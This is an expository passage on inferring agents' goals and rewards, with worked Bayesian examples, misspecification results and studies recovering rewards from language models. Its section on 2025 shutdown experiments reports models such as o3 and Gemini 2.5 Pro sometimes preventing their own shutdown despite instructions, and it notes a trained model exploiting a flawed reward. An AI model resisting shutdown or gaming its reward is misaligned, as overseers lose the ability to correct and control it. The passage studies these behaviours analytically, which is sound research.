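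People also differ in the concepts they use to divide up a scene. Someone who doesn't have the concept of a bike lane, or isn't thinking of it, may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who takes the concept for granted might infer that the person wants a bicycle to hit them.

In the cup example, an agent might count anything people drink from as a cup, and so bring the cup and the bowl. "Clear the table" doesn't describe this misreading. If the observer's list contains only "cup in the kitchen" and "clear the table", the plate left on the table rules out the second, and the observer has to attribute the agent's bringing the bowl to carelessness. If the list also contains "bring everything people drink from", the ratio in favour of that goal is 21 to 1.

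Rane and colleagues represent both cases with a *construal*, the agent's own simplified version of how the world works. The observer infers the construal and the reward together:

P(R, T̃ | τ) ∝ P(τ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here R is the reward and T̃ is what the agent believes its actions do. Standard IRL assumes that this belief is correct.

The test used three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The walls had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through, but some walkers took them for solid wall. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches. It reached pink in the one maze where it didn't need a notch, and went to yellow in the other two.

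A walker's construal can change which goal we infer they prefer. Suppose walkers go to the wrong goal by accident one time in 20. If everyone notices the notches, a walker who prefers pink made two mistakes and a walker who prefers yellow made one, so the evidence favours yellow by 19 to 1. If half of all walkers overlook the notches, a walker who prefers pink may have made no mistakes, and the evidence favours pink by about 9.5 to 1. The programs that Rane and colleagues tested differed in the same way. The one that inferred only rewards gave high confidence to a preference for yellow, while the one that also inferred construals favoured pink.

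They then showed the walks to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, compared with at least 98% in each of the three easier cases. People's judgements correlated with the program's at 0.97 when the program inferred construals and 0.76 when it didn't, but each figure comes from only four cases. The instructions told people that some walkers might not notice the notches, and that walkers always chose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use an omitted reason once they know of it, but it doesn't test whether they would think of it themselves.

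### Later plans, delays and demonstrations

A step can also serve a goal that the agent reaches only after the recording ends. The agent in the cup example might bring the plate and the bowl because it has to wash up in the evening. If the recording stops at the kitchen door, the plate and bowl look like part of the errand.

Longer recordings don't always solve this. Suppose someone waters a bare patch of soil every day for 60 days and picks tomatoes on day 61. A model in which she enjoys watering soil predicts 60 of the 61 days correctly. A model in which she wants tomatoes, but which expects them to ripen and the watering to stop on day 55, predicts only 54. An observer who scores the models on daily predictions will choose the wrong reward because the model with the right one has a small error about when tomatoes ripen. The choice matters once circumstances change, for example if a neighbour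 offers her a basket of ripe tomatoes.

Biases can cause similar trouble when they all push in the same direction. Suppose someone has ten days to fill in a tedious form. An observer assumes that on each day a person who cares about the form has a 50% chance of starting it, while a person who doesn't care has a 5% chance. After six days without a start, the evidence favours not caring by 47 to 1. But people often put off things that matter to them. If one in ten of those who care always leaves tedious work until the last day, the ratio drops to about 6 to 1.

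An agent may take some steps for the benefit of someone watching. An agent showing a trainee where the crockery goes might bring the plate and the bowl as part of the lesson. A person teaching a robot to reach for the left of two objects might swing the arm far out to the left to make the choice obvious, and an observer who missed the purpose might infer that the person dislikes the right-hand side of the table. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that the planner that earns the most reward is generally different from the one that reveals the most about the reward. The animated characters of Chandra and colleagues, described earlier, moved according to a planner of the second kind.

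### Routines instead of goals

An agent may also take a step out of habit, without weighing it against any goal. Someone who always picks up whatever is within reach when leaving a table will bring all three objects when asked for a cup. If one agent in 20 has this habit, the ratio in favour of "clear the table" can't rise above 20. Repeated deliveries by the same agent won't raise that limit, because the habit lasts.

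Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) model such routines directly in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. In their example, a driver who sees a pedestrian step onto a crosswalk can predict what the pedestrian will do from the usual routine for crossing a road, without working out where the pedestrian is going.

ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables) uses a language model to write short Python programs that would produce the observed actions. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, raising a program's weight for each action it predicts correctly and lowering it for each one it gets wrong, with a small allowance for error. The calculation resembles inverse planning, but it replaces the goal and the planner with a routine such as "if holding a toy, go to the chair; otherwise look for a toy".

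In one experiment, ten people acted out ten routines in a grid world with coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a walk and predicted the next five. The ROTE method was about as accurate as these human predictors and more accurate than three other methods, including one that infers goals and beliefs by inverse planning. It did better than people on repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L shape, but worse on some others, such as patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

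This comparison favours routines, because the researchers had asked people to follow them. A harder test used a simulated household, where agents controlled by language models did chores such as putting away toys. ROTE again predicted the next action best, but its accuracy fell when the researchers forced its programs into a rigid form with fixed states. The researchers suggest that traditional inverse planning might suit such settings better. The results support including routines among the possible explanations, but they don't show that routines can replace goals.

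ROTE also predicts only actions, and its makers don't claim that it recovers what an agent wants. In the cup example, "clear the table" and "pick up whatever is within reach" predict the same delivery. But if the plate is at the far end of the table, an agent trying to clear the table would walk round to fetch it, while one that habitually picks up whatever is within reach would leave it. An observer who considers both explanations knows to look for this kind of evidence.

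### Which errors an observer can afford

No observer can list every reason an agent might have, so it matters how wrong a model can be before its conclusions fail. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data. They treat a model of the agent as a function f that turns a reward into a policy. The agent really follows another function, g, and has the reward R*. The observer finds a reward R_h that satisfies

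f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model is robust to the error if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| The observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
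|---|---|---|
| The agent is always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule for each action | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong β |

The middle row supports the usual preference for noisy models. If an agent that wants only the cup usually brings only the cup, the pattern of its mistakes doesn't matter under the weaker standard. An agent with a wide gripper breaks this condition because it most often brings everything, which is not the best way to deliver a cup.

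The Boltzmann model tolerates an error in β when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, because a wrong β then only rescales the inferred reward. In the cup example, β changed the conclusion so much because the observer had seen only one delivery and had to weigh it against a prior.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct result. In 2022, they had presumed that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can reach 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

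The reason is potential shaping, described earlier. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged only if γ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose the observer assumes 0.99 but the agent's discount factor is 0.98. Two rewards that differ by a shaping term for 0.99 look the same to the observer, but for the agent a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′) doesn't cancel. If Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and zero elsewhere, the remainder is 10 units for every step that ends in the kitchen, as much as the effort of clearing the whole table. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a smaller error in γ can leave a remainder of this size.

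Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Suppose two options take equal effort and the agent prefers the first by 0.01 units. With β = 1, it chooses the first 50.25% of the time. If it preferred the second by the same amount, it would choose the first 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

That example also shows a limit of the result. Getting a preference of 0.01 units backwards loses almost no reward, but the distance measure ignores the overall size of a reward and treats the mistake as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible with others. They also note that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases, provided that the true reward is still among them. An observer who considers only three readings of an instruction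 has restricted the possibilities very tightly. This largely removes the danger from shaping, but the true reading may not be among the three.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of models and argues that some of the results should hold for nearly all of them.

### Contrived errors and ordinary ones

A guarantee can fail because of cases that rarely occur. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider both the worst case and more ordinary ones in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

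Their worst case concerns agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any model and any set of observations, they construct an agent that is almost identical to the model in every situation but leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. The agent differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a very narrow spike in the probability of a push of 0.314 hardly alters the agent's overall behaviour, but it completely alters the likelihood if the observer happened to see 0.314. There is no reason to expect real biases to line up with the data in this way.

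They then prove a more hopeful result under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. If the condition holds for both the agent and the model,

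average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and agent

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Improving the model then lowers the upper bound on the error in the reward.

The ceiling can still be high. In the cup example, suppose the worth of each extra object, w, lies between 0 and 6 units of effort. With β = 1, c is 0.09 and the multiplier 2/c is about 22. If w could be as high as 9, the multiplier would be about 405, because an agent that values the objects that highly almost always brings them, and its behaviour hardly changes with their exact worth.

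Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, so they also ran experiments. Simulated people in small grid worlds underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, others misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward.

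The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the observer's model in stages from a near-optimal player to the imitation, the inferred reward steadily improved.

These experiments are reassuring about ordinary biases, but the inference was easy because the observer had to find only a single number each time, such as the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that just one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption and to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. By that measure, doubling a reward can move it a long way without changing any preference, while a tiny reward and its exact opposite are close together even though they imply opposite preferences.

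The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that common mistakes can do little harm when the unknown part of the reward is small and well defined, while Skalse and Abate show that this isn't guaranteed when the reward could be almost anything.

### When a fault makes behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues found much larger errors when they simulated people with strong biases. An observer who treated these people as merely noisy could end up with worse beliefs about their rewards than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider when planning. The observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

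When the observer knew the bias, biased behaviour could reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour would. Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments, using eight departures from perfect rationality at different strengths. With enough data, seven of the eight were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

In their driving example, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer can't learn that preference from the merge. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. The researchers tried four possible rewards, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 0.25. The observer typically gave it 0.25 when the driver planned seven steps ahead and 0.50 when the driver planned three steps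 ahead.

Ordinary noise in the agent's choices can help too. Suppose the agent in the cup example values the plate at either 0 or 2 units, and carrying it takes 3. A perfectly rational agent leaves the plate behind in both cases. With β = 1, a noisy agent brings it 5% of the time if the plate is worth 0 and 27% of the time if it is worth 2, so an observer who watches enough deliveries can tell which value the agent places on it.

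All these biases were simulated, and the observer usually knew exactly how they worked, which we rarely know about the biases of real people. In many cases, though, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that treated the agent's errors as random noise. An observer that knew the agent was short-sighted, but used the wrong formula for it, also did better.

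So an observer who knows about a fault can still learn from the actions it doesn't affect. Suppose the agent's gripper always sweeps up whatever stands beside the cup, and the plate was beside it while the bowl was at the far end of the table. Taking the plate is then no evidence of how the agent read its instruction, but taking the bowl still favours "clear the table" by 21 to 1.

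## Testing an inferred reading, with cases from AI agents

An observer who doesn't know about a wide gripper or a pile of crockery can still test an inferred reading. One test is to check whether the agent had a goal at all, because comparing goals always puts one ahead of the others, even for a falling stone. A machine that picks up whatever touches its gripper and then rolls forward would also bring all three objects to the kitchen if the kitchen were straight ahead.

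### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds this possibility to the calculation. The paper describes a *device* by how it responds to each input and an *agent* by what it tries to achieve. Some systems fit both descriptions. A thermostat can be a device that turns on the heating when the room is cold, or an agent that wants the room at a certain temperature, and neither description is much simpler than the other. A network that picks moves in the board game Go may respond to each position without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of internal numbers.

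If the observer starts with even odds,

P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)]

The likelihood for "agent" averages over possible goals and error rates, and the one for "device" averages over possible ways of responding.

In the test, a triangle moves through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is directly ahead and to its own last move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons and makes a best move with some fixed but unknown probability.

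Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a corridor, and each step is the single best move towards only one of the balloons. If the triangle is an agent with that balloon as its goal, the ten moves have a probability of 1/11, averaged over all error rates. The agent has a one-in-four chance of having that goal, which reduces the probability to 1/44. If the triangle is instead a device, it has met the same situation ten times and responded in the same way each time, which has an average probability of 1/286. The walk is therefore 6.5 times as probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is a device.

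Now suppose the triangle turns through a side door after five steps, although the corridor ahead is clear. If the door is on the way to the balloon, the probability of these moves is still 1/44 for an agent. For a device it falls to 1/17,640, because the device would have responded to the same sight in two different ways. The evidence for an agent rises to about 400 to 1.

The table gives the likelihood ratios for four of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tried.

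| Path | Favoured description | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. If the observer had also considered a system that picks each move by rolling a four-sided die, the random path would have favoured that description over a device by 20 to 1.

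The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The evidence favoured a device by about a trillion to 1 when the agent model had a fixed goal, but favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 when the goal could change. The researchers chose all the paths, so these figures illustrate the calculation but don't measure how often it would be right about real machines.

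In the cup example, the list of possible explanations should include a machine that picks up whatever touches its gripper, alongside the readings of what an agent was trying to do. Only a further trial can distinguish that machine from an agent clearing the table.

### Measuring evidence of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement in an observer's predictions from assuming that the agent pursues a given goal. For a goal g,

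MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln P(a | s, g, β) − ln(1/n))]

P(a | s, g, β) comes from the maximum causal entropy model described earlier, and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E averages over the agent's actual behaviour. The observer picks the β that gives the best predictions, so doubling every reward doesn't change the result.

In their example, a mouse stands between two places that might have cheese, and can smell which one does. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, and gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. Over ten trials, these scores amount to typical odds in favour of the goal of about 7 to 1 for the first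 mouse and 1,024 to 1 for the mouse that always goes to the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative.

If an agent always brings all three objects and we ignore effort, the score for "clear the table" is ln 7, or 1.95, because only one of the seven plans achieves that goal. Four plans achieve "cup in the kitchen", so its score is ln(7/4), or 0.56. Every plan achieves "move any object", so its score is zero. Behaviour can't be evidence for a goal the agent would have achieved whatever it did.

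MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world where wind pushes the agent towards a cliff. They enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score for reaching it fell even though the agent acted optimally each time. When they used a program to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed higher. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so a goal narrower than its real one predicted its behaviour better.

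The measure can also lead us to mistake a means for an end. If an agent can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, it always scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, an agent that brings crockery to the kitchen to wash it scores at least as high for "crockery in the kitchen" as for "clean crockery".

Another problem is choosing what to measure. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong outcomes. A simple reflex to run towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69, so a high score does not rule out a device.

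### Finding a situation where the readings differ

In the cup example, one full delivery favoured "clear the table" by only 9.8 to 1 when there was a 10% chance that the objects had been in a pile. To rule out the pile, the observer can set the three objects apart and repeat the instruction. If the agent brings all three again, the ratio grows by a factor of about 445, to about 4,400 to 1. With prior odds of 100 to 1 against this misreading, the second delivery raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.98.

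Multiplying the ratios assumes that the agent reads the instruction the same way both times and that the two deliveries are independent given that reading. If one agent in a hundred has a gripper too wide to pick up only the cup, the deliveries are not independent. The combined ratio is then only about 98, and the probability of a misreading is 0.49.

The trial could also support the simple reading. Suppose one in a hundred agents that mean to clear the table stop after taking the cup. If the agent brings only the cup this time, this delivery favours the simple reading by 91 to 1. Combined with the first delivery and the prior, that makes the odds in favour of the simple reading about 925 to 1.

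Moving the plate and the bowl out of reach makes a better test, because it also deals with the gripper.

| Explanation | Objects apart but within reach | Plate and bowl at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reading | Cup only | Cup only |
| "Clear the table" | All three | All three |
| Wide gripper, or a reflex to pick up what is near | All three | Cup only |

The distance also makes a careless delivery less likely. If fetching each extra object takes 6 units of effort instead of 3, the ratio for a full delivery rises from 445 to about 164,000 at β = 1. The chance that some other reason was left out still limits how much this can prove.

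A robot can sometimes ask for the situation it needs to test a reading. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, described earlier, requests a new demonstration when it can't tell whether a person doesn't care about a laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

To decide what to ask about, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where someone either did or did not try to control the feature. If the distance to the laptop still varies widely after the robot has asked about it, the person probably doesn't care about that distance.

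In tests in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm, targeted requests led to more accurate rewards than random requests or additional demonstrations did. However, the question may influence the answer, since a person might start avoiding the laptop because the robot brought it up.

### Changing the instruction

The observer can also leave the table as it is and change the instruction, for example to "take only the cup, and leave the plate and the bowl". Suppose 95% of agents that misread the old instruction would now bring only the cup, and 5% of agents with a wide gripper would manage to. If the agent brings only the cup, the evidence favours a misreading over a wide gripper by 19 to 1, and if it still brings everything, the evidence favours the gripper by the same ratio.

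This test is less able to rule out that the agent understood the old instruction but preferred a clear table. The new instruction is clearer and more forceful, so it might also change the behaviour of an agent with that preference. The same difficulty came up in a dispute about language models.

### Why some language models did not accept shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models sometimes prevented the shutdown, even when they had been told to allow it. OpenAI's o3 did so often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

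At least three explanations are possible. The model may not have known which of its two instructions had priority. It may have known but had a strong tendency to finish its task anyway. Or it may have valued its own survival, whatever the task.

Researchers at Google DeepMind (2025) built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
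|---|---|
| No earlier instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths task was complete | 100% |

The test counted a run as a failure unless the model immediately asked for the next problem, so the two lowest figures overstate how often the model resisted. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in tests of 500 runs.

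The researchers concluded that the model had misjudged the priority between its instructions. The strength of the evidence against a survival drive depends on how often such a drive would make the model resist. If it would do so in 1% of runs despite a clear instruction, the chance of 1,000 runs without resistance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The result then favours, by 23,000 to 1, an explanation that predicts full compliance. If the drive would cause resistance in only one run in a thousand, the ratio is 2.7 to 1. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a powerful drive in this setting, but very weak evidence against a faint one. The runs also used nearly identical prompts, so they provide much less evidence about other settings.

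The last row of the table is the cleanest test of a survival drive, because the researchers restored the original instructions and changed only the timing of the shutdown. A model with a survival drive would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it, while a model that aimed only to finish its task would have no reason to resist once it was done. But this test can't distinguish confusion about which instruction took priority from a strong tendency to finish, since both predict that the model will comply once the task is complete.

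Changing the wording tests that only imperfectly, because the new prompt did more than clarify the priority. An order that overrides all others might also restrain a model that understood the original instruction but still tended to finish its task. The researchers had also explained how to comply, because the model sometimes interpreted accepting shutdown as doing nothing.

Palisade and the DeepMind researchers disagreed less about the facts than their dispute might suggest. Palisade found that clearer prompts reduced resistance to shutdown. In its reply to the DeepMind result, however, it reported that even the sentence giving shutdown priority over all other instructions had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested. It added that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that it too attributed the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks. The DeepMind researchers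 had tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own test and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves.

If models resisted shutdown only because they were confused about which instruction took priority, wording that makes the priority clear should end the resistance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some resistance would remain under this explanation, because a few models still misunderstand, and an 80% chance if models had either a strong tendency to finish tasks or a survival drive. Palisade's finding that some resistance remained then favours each of these explanations over confusion by 4 to 1, but it does not change the odds between them. Together with the result for shutdown after the task, it points to a tendency to finish the task that competes with other instructions and is stronger in some models than in others.

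Palisade also argued that it matters how many prompts someone tried before finding one that worked. If each new wording had a 10% chance of removing the resistance by luck, someone who tried 20 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked. Palisade said it had found the original behaviour on about its second attempt. The DeepMind researchers guarded against luck differently, by developing their prompt on Gemini and then giving it unchanged to the two OpenAI models, where it also worked. All three models date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

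The DeepMind researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When Gemini was told to allow shutdown and didn't comply, it wrote about finishing its task or keeping its progress, which supports an explanation based on the task. As of 2026, written reasoning can suggest readings to test, but it can't confirm a reading on its own, because a model may leave out something that affected its choice.

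### Rewards recovered from language models

Inverse reinforcement learning can also infer a reward from a language model's answers, treating them as behaviour. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested this on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a separate toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then gave the original and retrained models the same prompts and tried to recover that reward from the pairs of answers.

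Their reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal representation of a text. For each pair, the probability that the retrained model's answer is the better one is

P(o⁺ better than o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with α in place of β. If the retrained model's answer, o⁺, has a reward 2 units higher than the original's, o⁻, and α = 1, the probability of o⁺ is 0.88. The program starts with a bell-shaped prior on the weights and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

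For the two largest models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the recovered reward ranked the retrained model's answer higher in 75% and 77% of pairs. In separate tests, where the models were trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% for both. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some of the toxicity prompts, uncertainty about the reward predicted well which answers the keywords had affected, while the ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance.

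Five rounds of updating made the posterior much narrower than a single round did, but accuracy was about the same, at 75% and 76%. An inferred reward can therefore become more certain without predicting behaviour any better.

Retraining the original model on the recovered reward was a more demanding test. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text remained fluent. The first-round reward had ranked existing answers reasonably well, but it failed when a model was trained to write new answers that scored highly.

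The method shows what training changed, which is not necessarily a goal that the model pursues. The two answers in each pair came from different models, so no model chose between them. The recovered reward could also reflect changes in style that happened to accompany the drop in toxicity. Bou and colleagues could check their result because they had chosen the true reward, which an outside auditor usually doesn't know. They acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for more complex behaviour.

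*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the pairs that a recovered reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. The program can find these pairs from known toxicity labels or from near-ties in the recovered reward's scores. The study used 20,000 pairs for each family of small models, again with toxicity as the known target. The table gives results for a model with 410 million parameters. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the reward places a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one, and the distance measure ignores differences in scale.

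| Method | Ranking accuracy | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from close calls | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues say that the version in the last row had the lowest distance from the true reward, but by their own figures it was further away than the standard method. An auditor who could measure only how well each version sorted toxic from non-toxic text would have picked this one, because it sorted best, even though it was the worst at recovering the reward used in training.

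They also retrained a model on the recovered rewards. About 6% of its answers were still toxic with their method, compared with 9% with the standard method and 4% with the true reward. To explain the improvement, they prove that the extra constraints from failures leave fewer possible rewards. But if the retrained model happened to give the worse answer in some pair, a strict constraint based on that pair could exclude the true reward.

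*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) infers a reward to train a model rather than audit one. Its method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each answer with eight features, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A simple classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of D, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration.

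The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1, another language model, wrote them. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model and had a third model compare its answers before and after training.

| Training | Wins against the untrained model, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
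| Copying, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that copying alone did not capture. Learning how to weigh the features also worked better than maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. However, the evidence comes from a language model's judgements, and Wiliński and colleagues note that a model can still exploit a flawed reward that uses only a few named features. Using only those features does make a flaw easier to find, such as too much weight on length.

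A PARED reward describes how the demonstrations differ from the current model's answers, so the researchers keep refitting it as the model changes. If the model's answers came to match the demonstrations on all eight features, the classifier could do no better than set D to 1/2 for every answer. Every answer would then get the same reward, even though the demonstrator's preferences had not changed.
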